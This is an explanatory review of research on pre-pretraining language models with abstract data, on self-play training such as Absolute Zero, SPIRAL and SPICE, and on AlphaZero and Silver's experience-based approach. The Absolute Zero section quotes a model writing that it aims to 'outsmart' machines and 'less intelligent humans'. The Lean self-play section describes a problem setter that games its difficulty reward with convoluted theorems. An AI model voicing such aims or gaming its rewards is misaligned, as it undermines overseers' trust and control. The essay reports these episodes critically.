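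The 33% came from a single run, as Riazhskykh, Luu and Bojar (2026) point out in *Instability of LLM Pre-Pretraining*. They repeated the experiment with smaller models in six European languages, using two ways of splitting text into tokens and four bracket languages. They ran each combination three times from different random starting points. For their smallest models, 20 of the 48 combinations improved in all three runs, 6 got worse in all three, and the other 22 had mixed results. English did much better than the other languages, with consistent gains in seven of its eight combinations. Hu and colleagues probably found a real effect, but they tested it in English, where it is most reliable.

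Jiang and colleagues used a wider range of procedures, such as reversing a sequence, sorting it or removing duplicates, so that 1 2 2 becomes 1 2. They first tested very small models on a memory task in which the model reads 30 pairs of symbols, then sees one symbol again and has to give its partner. Training on brackets beforehand raised accuracy from about 10% to 98%. When they scrambled the order of the symbols in the best abstract data for each task, the benefit disappeared, so it came from the structure of the data.

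They then trained larger models on web text, code and mathematics problems. About 2 million abstract tokens, equal to only 0.3% of the web text, 0.2% of the code and 0.1% of the mathematics, were enough to improve the results on all three. Models trained first on abstract data needed only 55% of the web text, 67% of the code or 86% of the mathematics to match models trained without it. More abstract data did not always help further. The team had picked the three procedures for these tests because they worked best on smaller collections of text and code, so the choice drew on a little information about human data.

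### Random automata in place of text

Lee and colleagues wanted data with more variety than any one bracket language. Each of their sequences starts with a 12-by-12 grid whose cells each hold one of ten states, chosen at random. The update rule is a small, untrained neural network with random weights, which computes a cell's next state from the states of the cell and its eight neighbours. The generator draws a new network for every sequence.

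Many random rules produce grids that freeze or repeat, so the generator keeps only sequences that remain more than half their original size after gzip compression. It then cuts every grid into 36 two-by-two patches and treats each of the 10,000 possible patches as a token. A sequence of 1,024 tokens holds about 27 grids. The full training set has 164 million tokens, or roughly 160,000 sequences, and an ordinary processor can produce it in minutes.

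*Perplexity* measures how badly a model predicts text. A perplexity of 14 means that the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 14 equally likely tokens. Here are the final perplexities for models with 1.6 billion weights after different first stages:

| Main training data | No first stage | Automata | Brackets | Web text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 14.66 | 13.82 | 14.36 | 14.69 |
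| Code | 1.92 | 1.84 | 1.85 | 1.89 |
| Mathematics | 8.11 | 7.70 | 7.91 | 8.14 |

The automata stage lowered perplexity by 4% to 6%, and the models reached the ordinary model's final score up to 1.6 times as fast. On educational web pages, the improvement grew from 4% to 6% when the team enlarged the model from 1.6 billion to 3 billion weights and increased the training text to match.

Training first on automata even worked better than training first on ten times as many tokens of ordinary text. Lee and colleagues suggest that a model learns mostly shallow patterns from its first text, whereas it has to work out a rule for every automaton. But the text-first models also had their training algorithm restarted between the two stages, and Stern and colleagues found that such a restart made their own text-first models worse. The comparison may therefore understate how much the same amount of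 text can help.

The most helpful automata produced sequences roughly as hard to compress as the data they prepared the model for. For code, which compresses to 32% of its size, sequences that compress to 30–40% helped most. For web pages and mathematics, which compress to 60–70%, the least compressible sequences helped most.

### Small gains in reasoning

If the automata had taught the models to reason, the effect should be clearest on reasoning tests, but the gains there were small. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics word problems, the share of problems solved in at least one of 32 attempts rose from 36.6% to 37.9%. With one attempt, it rose from 3.8% to 4.4%. These gains are statistically significant, but the automata models did not significantly outscore models trained first on brackets.

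On BigBench-Lite, a mixed set of language and logic questions, the automata models correctly answered 36.5% within four attempts, compared with 33.5% for models that began with educational web text and 25.9% for models with no first stage. With a single attempt, the automata models did slightly worse than models with no first stage, at 15.0% against 15.4%. On HumanEval, a programming test, they did not do significantly better than models trained the ordinary way. Overall, starting with automata clearly improved text prediction but helped with problem solving only slightly, if at all.

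To find which part of the network carried the benefit, Lee and colleagues reset one part at a time after the automata stage and then trained on text as usual. Resetting the attention layers, which let a model draw on earlier tokens, hurt results most on both web pages and code. The other main part is the feed-forward layers, which process each position separately. Keeping what these layers had learned from automata, rather than resetting them, made results worse on web pages and barely affected code.

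The automata-trained models also had 22 times as many attention units that help continue repeated patterns as models with random weights had. When a symbol appears for the second time, these units retrieve information about what followed it the first time. But the models with random weights were untrained, so this comparison doesn't show that training on automata develops this ability better than training on text would.

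Jiang and colleagues found the reverse for ordinary language. Keeping only the feed-forward layers from their abstract stage worked better than keeping only the attention layers, and on web text it also worked better than keeping all the layers. Attention mattered more for pure code. The two teams used different abstract data, so what a model learns and where it stores it may depend heavily on how the data was generated. That would weaken the idea that there is a single reasoning skill that any rich enough structure can teach.

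### A different starting point closes the gap

Stern and colleagues repeated one of the automata experiments, using a model with 400 million weights and about 9 billion tokens of web pages. The automata stage improved perplexity by 5.4%, compared with 8.6% in the original experiment, but Stern and colleagues had to guess some settings that Lee and colleagues had not specified.

They then narrowed the bell curve from which the embeddings' random starting values are drawn, reducing its standard deviation from 1 in the original code to 0.02, as in a widely used software library. This improved the model without automata by 9.0%, more than the automata had improved it. The model with automata improved by less, and the two became indistinguishable.

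Lee and colleagues had looked for an explanation of this kind. They started one model from random weights with the same simple statistics as automata-trained weights, and another from a formula that imitates useful attention patterns. The first lowered perplexity from 17.83 to only 17.77 and the second to 17.81, while real automata training lowered it to 16.32. So the automata stage does more than rescale weights. But neither alternative seems to have fixed the embeddings, since that should have lowered perplexity much further.

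One possible explanation is that the body of the network adapts to oversized embeddings during the automata stage, so it is already adapted when training on text begins with new embeddings of the same size. A model that skips this stage has to adapt while it is learning from text. If so, the automata stage helped with a problem that a one-line change to the code also solves.

Stern and colleagues did not look for the best amount of automata data under the new starting scheme in this experiment, but they did in a second set of experiments, which used a model with 336 million weights and three starting schemes. With only 50 million or 100 million tokens of text, roughly as much language as a person may learn from, models started on either automata or brackets still did better than the best ordinary model. With a billion tokens, the benefit disappeared under the best scheme but remained under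 the other two.

### What the same computing time could buy

In those experiments, the abstract stage was extra: both models read the same text, and one of them also had more computation. Stern and colleagues next fixed the total computation, so that anything spent on abstract data came out of the budget for text. They searched for the best model size and training settings separately for each method. The scores below are in bits per byte, another measure of how badly a model predicts text:

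| Share of computation | Smallest budget | Nine times larger |
|---|---|---|
| All on text | 0.9794 | 0.8733 |
| 1% on automata | 0.9803 | 0.8751 |
| 5% on automata | 0.9830 | 0.8765 |
| 1% on brackets | 0.9802 | 0.8765 |
| 5% on brackets | 0.9828 | 0.8763 |

Text alone has the lowest score in both columns, although the 1% differences are close to the variation between runs. The abstract stage did little harm, but showed no sign that it would start to help with larger budgets. A model with 881 million weights, trained on 50 billion tokens, gained nothing from either kind of data.

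Surprisingly, when the models had only 100 million different tokens of text, training on them again was a better use of computation than training on any abstract data, even though abstract data is supposed to help when text is scarce. This is consistent with the gains with extra computation, because abstract data can improve a model that has little text, but by less than repeating the text does.

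A few benchmark scores were higher after an abstract first stage. At the smallest budget, training first on invented names and values that the model had to recall later in the same document raised the average on 22 tests from 0.088 to 0.108. Training first on ordinary web text raised it to 0.106, so the gain probably had little to do with abstraction.

### Forgetting and lasting effects

Stern and colleagues also kept testing their models on the abstract data after the switch to text. Performance began to fall immediately. The same happened when the first stage used computer code, whose words and names do appear in ordinary text, which suggests that the models had not merely stopped expecting unfamiliar symbols. Mixing the abstract data into every batch of text preserved the ability but did not significantly improve the models' predictions of text.

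Three papers from August and September 2026 report lasting benefits. The largest study so far, *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues, 2026), trained models of up to 7 billion weights on brackets for 500 steps, then on text for 10,000 steps or more. Across three model sizes and four mixtures of text, average benchmark scores rose by at least 0.6 points in 9 of 12 cases. In a longer run with 100 billion tokens of text, the bracket stage saved a model with 3 billion weights at least 21 billion tokens, far more than the stage itself used. A first stage on ordinary text had almost no effect.

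The equal-compute objection therefore does little to weaken this result. The objection about starting points still applies, because Yamaguchi and colleagues used a single scheme for the initial weights and ran most configurations only once. They also reject the original explanation by grammar, because the models that improved most on benchmarks were not consistently the ones that got better at telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. Only the abstract tasks that improved long-range retrieval, such as repeating a list of nouns from much earlier in a passage, raised benchmark scores. Riazhskykh and colleagues also did not find that shuffled brackets, whose links cross each other, help more in languages whose sentences contain more crossing links.

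Logic is the most direct way to test whether abstract data can teach reasoning. *Logic Before Language* (Cheng, Aletras and Valentino, 2026) generated derivations from 247 rules. One rule takes "if G then Q", "if F then P" and "G or F", and concludes "Q or P". The model is given the premises, the goal and the steps so far, and has to write the next step. The generator renames the symbols at random so the model can't rely on particular letters. The rules contain no facts about the world, but people spent more than two thousand years working them out, so the data carry human knowledge about which conclusions follow from which premises.

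After 100 billion tokens of text, the logic-trained model's perplexity was only about 1% lower than the ordinary model's, the same improvement as the bracket-trained model showed. But it averaged 87.4% on 17 simple skills, such as changing word forms and understanding a passage, compared with 77.3% for the ordinary model and 80.3% for the bracket-trained one. These leads are large, but the team trained each model only once and kept only tasks on which at least one model with an abstract stage had reached 80%, which excluded any task that only the ordinary model learned well. This selection is less likely to explain the lead over the bracket-trained model, because either kind of abstract training could qualify a task.

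In *Lasting Effects of Abstract Pretraining Beyond Perplexity*, Shinnick, Saratchandran and colleagues (2026) found a narrower benefit and tested it more carefully. Their models first learned to track a stack, a pile of symbols from which only the top one can be removed. After "add A, add B, remove, add C", the stack holds A and C. The models then trained on text, and finally on questions that take several steps, such as finding where the director of a film was born. The stack training raised scores on these questions by up to 3.9 points out of 100. It did not improve text prediction, and the larger of the two models predicted text slightly worse.

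The stack stage improved scores on questions where each step depends on the one before, but not consistently on questions that compare two separate facts. The advantage remained after 2.7 billion tokens of text. The stack stage helped most at the very beginning, less in the middle of training on text, and not at all afterwards. Training on a queue, in which the oldest symbol leaves first, lowered scores, though it seems just as good an exercise in keeping track.

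This is compatible with the forgetting that Stern and colleagues observed. A model might lose the ability to predict bracket strings but keep an attention pattern it formed while learning them. Stern and colleagues also accept that an average over many tests can hide narrow skills, and their own models improved on some tests and got worse on others. The evidence that an abstract stage improves language prediction in general is now weak, at least for well-initialised models with plenty of text. There is better evidence that it improves particular skills, such as retrieval and following a chain of steps. However, the stack experiments used models with at most 360 million weights, and nobody has yet repeated the logic and stack results across different initialisation schemes.

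### Why text always comes afterwards

A model trained only on cellular automata can't take a reasoning test in English. Its vocabulary consists of grid patches, so it needs training on English text before it can be tested.

Lee and colleagues tried to get round this by replacing each distinct token in a passage of text with an automata token, so that repeated words stayed recognisable but lost their meaning. They then tested a model trained only on automata on the disguised text. Its predictions improved somewhat early in training, then got worse. The test resembles Bloem's test of a model trained on the output of random networks. It shows that text and automata share some patterns of repetition, but provides little evidence about reasoning.

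Other tests use abstract tasks instead of text. One is the memory task, where training on brackets helped so much. In another, Shinnick and colleagues took a model straight from stacks to a puzzle about following links between points, and it learned to follow four links almost perfectly. In both cases the models had further training on the new task, so the abstract stage helped them learn another formal exercise faster but didn't give them an ability they could use immediately.

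In most of the language experiments, the main training uses far more data than the abstract stage. The 164 million automata tokens preceded between 4 billion and 98 billion tokens of human data. The finished model has been trained on text about people, computers and AI like any other language model, so pre-pretraining as practised doesn't isolate it from knowledge of the real world. These experiments also can't show that reasoning is separable from knowledge, because the model may have learned most of its reasoning from the text. The benefit of pre-pretraining also seems to depend on the kind of text, since Yamaguchi and colleagues found that it collapsed when they removed web pages from the main training data.

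Lee and colleagues eventually want to train on a great deal of abstract data and only a little text, but this mix is mostly untested. Stern and colleagues came closest, training a model on 500 million automata tokens and 50 million text tokens. It predicted text better than an ordinary model trained on the same text, but both scored barely above guessing on the set of 22 tests. Generating more automata data alone may not improve on this. With ten or fifteen states per cell, the benefit peaked at an intermediate amount of data and then levelled off, although with two states it kept growing.

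A fairer test of the hypothesis would give two models the same small body of simple text. One model would first train at length on abstract data, while the other would use the same amount of computation for extra passes over the text. Each would start from the initial weights that work best for it. Both would then try to solve new problems that use only words from the text and whose answers do not appear in it.

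## Language models that train by playing against themselves

Self-play for language models reverses the order of pre-pretraining, which puts abstract data before human text. It starts with a model already trained on a vast amount of text, then trains it further on problems it generates or on games against copies of itself. The models get better at mathematics even though no person writes the problems or the answers. Researchers disagree about where the improvement comes from.

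### A model that sets its own programming problems

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, use one language model as both setter and solver. Each problem consists of a program, an input and the resulting output. Suppose a program doubles a number and adds 1, so that 3 gives 7. The solver can face three tasks:

- *Deduction:* given the program and the 3, find the output.
- *Abduction:* given the program and the 7, find an input that produces it.
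- *Induction:* given some pairs of inputs and outputs and a short description, write a program that also works on hidden pairs.

A round of training has four steps:

1. The setter reads a few earlier problems and writes a different one. For induction, it takes an existing program and adds new inputs and a description.
2. The Python interpreter runs the program twice. It rejects programs that crash, use certain risky software packages or give different outputs on the two runs. Otherwise, the output becomes the right answer.
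3. The solver tries the problem several times, and Python checks each attempt.
4. Reinforcement learning updates the model in both roles.

The solver earns 1 for a right answer and loses points for a wrong or badly formatted one. The setter's reward depends on the solver's success rate, *s*:

reward = 0 if s = 0 or s = 1, and 1 − s otherwise

| Success rate | Setter's reward |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
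| 0.5 | 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 |
| 1 | 0 |

The setter's reward is highest for problems the solver rarely solves, although Zhao and colleagues describe it as favouring moderate difficulty. For example, the setter earns 0.9 for a problem the solver gets right a tenth of the time.

They tested the trained models on three sets of programming problems and six of mathematics:

| Starting model | Programming | Mathematics | Average |
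|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 52.0 → 55.2 | 27.5 → 38.4 | 39.8 → 46.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Coder | 56.6 → 61.6 | 23.9 → 39.1 | 40.2 → 50.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 28.5 → 31.6 | 3.4 → 6.8 | 16.0 → 19.2 |

The Coder version of Absolute Zero beat the best comparable model trained on human-chosen problems, which scored 48.6. But that model started from plain Qwen2.5-7B, and Absolute Zero scored only 46.8 when it started from the same model. Among models that started from Coder, Absolute Zero was well ahead of the next best, which scored 44.3.

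Training the setter made only a small difference. When Zhao and colleagues trained only the solver, the plain model's average score fell from 46.8 to 45.4.

### Tic-tac-toe, poker and bargaining

*SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) trains one language model to play both sides of tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker (a tiny version of poker with three cards) and a simple negotiation game. All three are zero-sum, so one side's gain is the other's loss. The model receives a reward only at the end of each game, with 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw.

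Moving first is an advantage in tic-tac-toe, so the training program compares each result with the average for that game and that side. Without this correction, the models stopped writing out their reasoning and their mathematics scores fell from 35% to 12%.

Qwen3-4B-Base, a model with 4 billion weights, raised its average score on eight tests, six of them in mathematics, from 34.0 to 44.5. Its score on AMC 2023, a set of competition problems, rose from 42.4 to 61.6. Training on Kuhn poker alone raised the average to 43.4.

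Liu and colleagues compared self-play with three other ways of learning from the games:

- *A fixed opponent.* A model that always played Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite went from winning none of its games to winning 62.5%, but gained less on the reasoning tests. In self-play the win rate stays near 50%, because the opponent improves too.
- *An opponent that moves at random.* Training collapsed.
- *Imitation.* A model that copied 25,000 winning games reached 39.7, more than half of the self-play gain. But a model eight times larger had played those games, so the copy may have picked up that model's way of reasoning as well as lessons from the games.

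They also used GPT-4.1 to look for reasoning habits in the game transcripts and the mathematics solutions. Late in training, the model worked case by case in 72% of games and 71% of solutions. It calculated expected values in 78% of games but only 28% of solutions. These results are compatible with habits transferring from games to mathematics, but a model trained on many worked solutions would already be able to split a problem into cases.

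Other results from the same experiments suggest that the games partly replaced ordinary instruction training. Before self-play, the base model won 17.5% of its tic-tac-toe games against Gemini 2.0 Flash, fewer than a player choosing moves at random (24.5%), probably mainly because it struggled to give a usable answer. An instruction-tuned model without SPIRAL training averaged 57.6% across six games, close to the 59.5% averaged by the model trained on all three training games. Self-play also raised reasoning test scores by 8 to 10.5 points in three models fresh from pretraining, but by only 2.0 and 1.4 points in two that developers had already trained further.

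### From five games to two others

ORBIT, the method in *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL* (February 2026), trains Qwen3 models on rock-paper-scissors, Minesweeper, Hangman, Wordle and Blackjack, without a problem-setter or an opponent that learns. The model gets three attempts at each puzzle and earns a point for every success, so, like AdA, it can use the early attempts to explore.

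The researchers then tested the models on two games absent from training: finding a way through a maze while seeing only the neighbouring squares, and Mastermind, in which the player guesses a hidden code. They also trained a model on the same five games by ordinary reinforcement learning, with one attempt at a time. These are the success rates on the third attempt for models with 8 billion weights:

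| Game | Starting model | Ordinary training | ORBIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 22% | 45% | 55% |
| Mastermind | 27% | 21% | 59% |

After failing a maze once, the ORBIT model visited an average of 4.69 new squares on its second attempt, compared with 1.64 for the starting model and 4.11 for a model given ordinary training. So it learned to try something different after failing, though in the maze most of that improvement also came with ordinary training. The ORBIT model, which has 14 billion weights, matched OpenAI's GPT-5.2 on these games.

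This result is better evidence of a new skill than the mathematics scores are. Both trained models began with the same weights and played the same games, so familiarity with the answer format can't explain ORBIT's lead. The result also fits the suspicion that practice in many artificial environments helps models with the hidden rules of DiG-bench. But there were only two test games, and nobody tested the models on anything other than games. Hangman and Wordle also require knowledge of English words.

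### What "zero data" leaves out

"Zero data" in *Absolute Zero* means that the last stage of training uses no outside problems or answers. The model's starting weights come from training on human text and code, whereas AlphaZero began its self-play with random weights. Zhao and colleagues gave their model one starting program, which returns its input unchanged, but they note that it could have begun without one. This was possible because the model had already learned to program.

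The gains also depend on the model's earlier training and size. Coder began 3.6 points behind the plain model in mathematics and finished 0.7 points ahead. Coder models with 3, 7 and 14 billion weights gained an average of 5.7, 10.2 and 13.2 points, respectively.

This training does not isolate the model from knowledge of the real world either. While writing a programming problem for the solver, the Llama version wrote that its aim was to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". Zhao and colleagues call this an "uh-oh moment". The passage shows that the model knew about humans, which Python puzzles would not have taught it, though a single odd passage is not evidence of a plan.

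### Improvement from random rewards

It is harder to credit the games for a model's gains because random rewards can also raise scores. Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics problems but assigned the rewards at random. Its score on MATH-500, a widely used test, rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 when they rewarded right answers, according to a review, *Checking the Checkers* (2026). With random rewards, Llama and OLMo2 improved little or got worse.

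Random rewards contain no information about which answers are right, so the model must have had the ability already. Researchers disagree about how the training brought it out:

- *The training algorithm.* Reinforcement learning programs often limit ("clip") how much one update can change a probability. Shao and colleagues suspect that this favours whatever the model already tends to do, which for this model includes reasoning in the style of computer code.
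- *Memorised tests.* *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) reproduces the effect in Qwen, even with rewards for wrong answers, and attributes it to test problems in the training text. Shown the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6% of them, while Llama-3.1-8B could complete 3.8%. On new problems, only correct rewards gave stable gains. The standard chat format also lowered the Qwen base models' initial scores, so some of the improvement may just be recovery from an unsuitable prompt.
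- *A stronger model.* Others reply that the clipping effect is too small and that some models outside the Qwen family improve too. On their account, a more accurate model produces fewer wrong answers for chance to reward, so random training does it less harm. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) adds that clipped updates under random rewards mainly change how varied the model's answers are.

Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, tested these explanations on OLMo2 checkpoints. They used newly generated arithmetic problems, so memorised tests can't account for everything they found. In one experiment, they took a checkpoint from the end of general pretraining and another from slightly later, after 5 billion tokens of more carefully chosen text. Both trained on identical sets of answers with identical random rewards. The table gives the average gain in percentage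 points over 16 runs:

| Source of the answers | Earlier checkpoint | Later checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier checkpoint | 0.6 | 4.5 |
| Later checkpoint | 2.9 | 13.7 |

Since the answers and rewards were the same, the difference within each row must come from the model being trained. This difference may not show in a model's current score. Mao and colleagues rewarded two checkpoints for right answers. Both started at 3.5%, but in their best runs one reached 8.5% and the other 55%.

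Another experiment replaced the questions with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem and show the reasoning. In the best of 32 runs, the score rose from 20.5% to 68.5%. Without the instruction, no run ever scored above 23%. Picking the best run exaggerates the effect, because the choice depends on the test answers. But the result still means a model can become much better at arithmetic without seeing any arithmetic problems or any sign of which answers are right.

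If gibberish can raise mathematics scores, a rise after tic-tac-toe is weak evidence that the game taught any mathematics. Liu and colleagues argue that random rewards can't explain SPIRAL's gains, because playing against a random opponent made the model worse. But a player still has to make legal moves and complete a line to beat a random opponent, so those rewards weren't random. A closer control would keep the self-play games but pick the winner at random.

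However, the gains from random rewards largely vanished on AIME 2025, a recent competition, whereas SPIRAL raised Qwen3-4B-Base's score on it from 6.2 to 13.3. Self-play may therefore teach a model to use what it knows more reliably, which would be a real improvement, though much less than learning to reason from games.

### The same answer in a different place

Part of a measured gain from training can come from how the scoring program finds answers. In *Same Answer, New Box*, Lyu (2026) studied models trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics, which learn to put the final answer in a marked box. A scoring program that looks mainly in the box misses a base model's answer when it is written as "The correct answer is B". Lyu compared four pairs of models, each with one model that had the training and one that did not. With such scoring programs, the average gain on multiple-choice tests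 outside mathematics was 22.5 points. The gain was 4.0 points when Lyu scored the same outputs with a program that also read answers in the text.

Lyu did not test self-play models, and found almost no such effect in a larger pair of models trained by another method. The effect was also close to zero on ordinary mathematics questions, which both models already answered in the box. The problem is therefore more likely to affect SPIRAL's two multiple-choice tests. Those tests also used different prompts, with worked examples only for the base model.

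### Why self-play levels off

So far, the gains from self-play have slowed as training continues. This matters because a model that could keep setting itself useful problems would depend less and less on its starting knowledge. SPIRAL's gains began to level off with longer training, and after about 200 steps the smallest Absolute Zero model seemed to stop improving on the kinds of problem it set itself. R-Zero, in which a model invents questions and has no outside check on the answers, gets worse after three or four rounds. By then, the share of its training answers that are correct has fallen from 79% to 63%.

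Liu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *SPICE*, give the setter documents to read. It writes a question whose answer is in the document, and the solver has to answer without seeing the text. They trained the rival methods themselves and compared average scores on eleven tests:

| Training | Qwen3-4B-Base | Qwen3-8B-Base |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.8 | 43.0 |
| R-Zero | 39.5 | 46.3 |
| Absolute Zero | 40.7 | 46.5 |
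| SPICE, with 20,000 documents | 44.9 | 48.7 |

In a separate comparison, the smaller model scored 43.9 with documents and 40.7 without them. Documents also helped in SPADE, where removing them left the games nearly identical to one another. But the setter's reward matters about as much. When the SPICE setter kept its documents but used Absolute Zero's reward, the model scored 40.7, compared with 44.9 under a reward that does peak at a success rate of one half.

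Wrong answers can't be the only reason for levelling off, because progress also levels off when a computer checks every step. In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained a model to prove theorems in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs, aiming to solve as many as possible of 3,323 target problems. A problem setter that was rewarded only for difficulty and had no targets to work towards produced plenty of hard problems, but a model trained on them solved no more of the target problems than one trained with ordinary reinforcement learning.

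Showing the setter an unsolved target and prompting it for a simpler, related problem worked better. Over a long run, however, the setter began making problems hard by making them convoluted. Eventually, more than 80% of its theorems had conclusions of the form "this or that or that", compared with under 10% of the targets. Bailey and colleagues added a "guide", a copy of the starting model that scores each problem for relevance and elegance. This kept the problems sensible and raised the estimated ceiling on the share of targets solved from 65.5% to 67.1%. After 200 rounds, the 7-billion-weight model had solved more targets than a 671-billion-weight model solved with four attempts at each.

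Leaving the setter untrained avoided the convoluted problems, but the solver soon learned all it could from that setter's problems. The solver can also stall training. Under one training algorithm, its answers became so uniform that it solved each problem either every time or never, so the setter got no reward to learn from.

The method that kept improving therefore had two sources of human guidance. People supplied the targets, and the guide's standard for elegance came from its training data and from instructions that Bailey and colleagues revised after reading the bad problems.

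### Separating the games from the starting weights

An experiment on pretrained models could at least show how much the content of the games matters. It would train two groups of copies of one model on the same games, with winners decided by the rules in one group and by coin toss in the other. A third group would get ordinary training in following instructions. All the copies would need the same amount of computation, the same test prompts and a scoring program that finds answers wherever they appear, and the test problems should be newly generated. Because Mao and colleagues' runs varied so much, the experimenters should also report averages over many runs, not the best one.

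Repeating this on checkpoints from different stages of pretraining would help to show whether the games teach reasoning or draw out reasoning the model already learned from text. If they teach it, they should help a model trained on little text, whereas if they draw it out, the gains should appear only after the model has trained on enough. Mao and colleagues found the second pattern for arithmetic, where even rewarding right answers did little for early checkpoints.

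Researchers could attribute a model's performance to the games alone only if it started with random weights, but then, like a model trained only on cellular automata, it couldn't read a mathematics question. The training and the test would have to share a formal notation that the model could learn without human text. Mathematical proof is one candidate. Bailey and colleagues mention a system by Poesia and others (2024) that starts with only axioms and builds up mathematics by setting itself theorems to prove.

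## From AlphaZero to Ineffable Intelligence

AlphaZero began with random weights, so everything its networks learned about chess, shogi and Go came from the rules and from games against itself. David Silver, who led the work at DeepMind, now wants to build a superintelligence in a similar way.

### How AlphaZero learned

*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaZero, which combines a neural network with a search. The network takes a position and gives each possible move a probability, *p*. It also predicts the result of the game as a value, *v*, where 1 is a win, 0 a draw and −1 a loss. At the start of training, both outputs are meaningless.

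The search uses the rules to look ahead. Before each move in training, it runs 800 simulations from the current position. They favour moves that the search has tried less often, that the network gives a high probability, and that have led to promising positions. If a simulation reaches the end of a game, the rules determine the score. Otherwise the network estimates it.

Here is an invented example with three possible moves:

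| Move | Network's probability | Visits by the search | Share of visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 200 | 0.25 |
| B | 0.30 | 560 | 0.70 |
| C | 0.10 | 40 | 0.05 |

The network preferred A, but the search found a strong reply to it and spent most of its visits on B. AlphaZero picks its move at random according to the shares in the last column, and the same player logic chooses the opponent's moves. When the game ends with result *z*, training adjusts the weights to reduce this penalty:

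(z − v)² − the sum of π log p over all moves

Here π is a move's share of the visits. If the network had predicted 0.2 and the player won, the first part would be 0.8², or 0.64. The second part is about 1.09, and would fall to 0.75 if the network's probabilities matched the shares exactly. A further small term keeps the weights from growing too large.

The next search then starts from better estimates and finds better moves, which give the network better targets. When the network and the search make the same mistake, the results of finished games correct the network.

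AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, a champion chess program, after four hours of training on thousands of Google's specialised chips. In a 100-game match against Stockfish, it won 28 games and drew 72. It won 90 of 100 shogi games against the champion program Elmo, and 60 of 100 Go games against AlphaGo Zero, an earlier DeepMind program trained for three days. The chess and shogi matches didn't compare the programs at equal computing power, because they ran on different kinds of hardware. AlphaZero also learned to play the 12 most popular human chess openings without seeing a human game.

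### One method, three networks

Aske Plaat's textbook *Learning to Play* (2020) credits AlphaZero with being the first program to show that it is possible to be both general and strong. But only the method was general. Silver and colleagues used almost the same settings for all three games, but trained a separate network for each one:

| | Chess | Shogi | Go |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board | 8 × 8 | 9 × 9 | 19 × 19 |
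| Grids of numbers describing a position | 119 | 362 | 17 |
| Moves the network can choose from | 4,672 | 11,259 | 362 |
| Games played in training | 44 million | 24 million | 21 million |
| Training time | 9 hours | 12 hours | 34 hours |

AlphaZero's chess network can't take a shogi position as input. The team didn't test whether training on chess would help a network learn shogi faster, so AlphaZero provides no evidence of transfer. It shows that one method can learn several games without human examples, but not that learning a game makes a system more intelligent in general.

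The team also listed the human knowledge they had used. They matched the network's design to the grid of the board, scaled the randomness in its play to the typical number of legal moves, and ended games that went on too long. Most importantly, they gave the search the exact rules, so AlphaZero could always calculate what a move would do. Nobody has a perfect simulator like that for a hospital or an economy. A later DeepMind program, MuZero, learned to play without being told the rules (Kahn, 2026, *Longtime Google DeepMind researcher David Silver leaves*), but it still needed a game to practise on.

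### The argument for experience

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) argue that when AI moved from games to human text, it became able to attempt a far wider range of tasks but lost the ability to discover knowledge for itself. Programs like AlphaZero discovered their own strategies, but only for closed problems with a precisely defined reward. Language models get their knowledge from people. Silver and Sutton want systems that are as versatile as language models and discover things for themselves.

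In "Welcome to the Era of Experience", David Silver and Richard Sutton say they think human data can't take AI to superhuman intelligence. Developers have used, or soon will have used, most of the text that could still improve a strong system, and no text contains discoveries that people haven't made yet. A fixed procedure for generating artificial data won't work for long either, because the system will outgrow it. So they think a system must produce its own data by acting and observing the results, which lets the data improve as the system does. AlphaZero did this by playing against itself, so its opponent was always as good as it was.

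Silver and Sutton also object to having people judge a system's answers before anyone has tried them, because the system then can't discover a strategy that the judges don't appreciate. Kahn gives the example of move 37 in AlphaGo's second game against the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. The experts commenting on the game were sure it was a mistake, but it turned out to be key to winning. If those experts had scored AlphaGo's moves in training, they would have taught it not to play that one. Silver and Sutton prefer "grounded" rewards, which measure consequences. For instance, a person can help provide a grounded reward by eating a cake and reporting whether it tasted good, but not by guessing from the recipe.

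Finally, they argue that a system must be able to test the ideas it has learned from humans. An AI trained on human thought from 300 years ago might have reasoned about physics in Newton's terms. People moved beyond Newton's physics by running experiments, and an AI without data from the real world would remain "an echo chamber of existing human knowledge".

"Welcome to the Era of Experience" mostly argues for learning in the real world. Silver and Sutton's examples include fitness trackers, telescopes and laboratory robots, and they say that earlier agents trained in simulators never progressed to real-world problems.

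### Silver's superlearner

Silver's company, Ineffable Intelligence, plans to use simulations and no human data. In *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, Huang and Lin, writing on behalf of Sequoia, one of the company's main investors, describe a "superlearner" that would learn entirely from the consequences of its own actions "in a world built to teach it". It would start with basic motor skills, and could go on to rediscover language, science and mathematics and then surpass what people have done in them. According to NVIDIA, which is developing training infrastructure with the company, Silver considers the problem of building systems that know what humans know largely solved. He calls discovering new knowledge the harder problem.

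It is unclear what these simulations will contain. FutureSearch's *How Long Will David Silver's Ineffable Intelligence Stay Dark?* notes that Wired found Silver "cagey" about them.

How much a simulation can teach depends on the subject. A system can discover a new theorem in any world where it can check a proof. But Huang and Lin also imagine a machine that works out the laws of physics from first principles, and the laws of a simulation are whatever its programmers wrote. In a world built on Newton's equations, a system could rediscover those equations, but no experiment there would reveal quantum mechanics. It could imagine other laws, but would need evidence from outside to tell which are true. Similarly, agents might invent a language, but it wouldn't be English.

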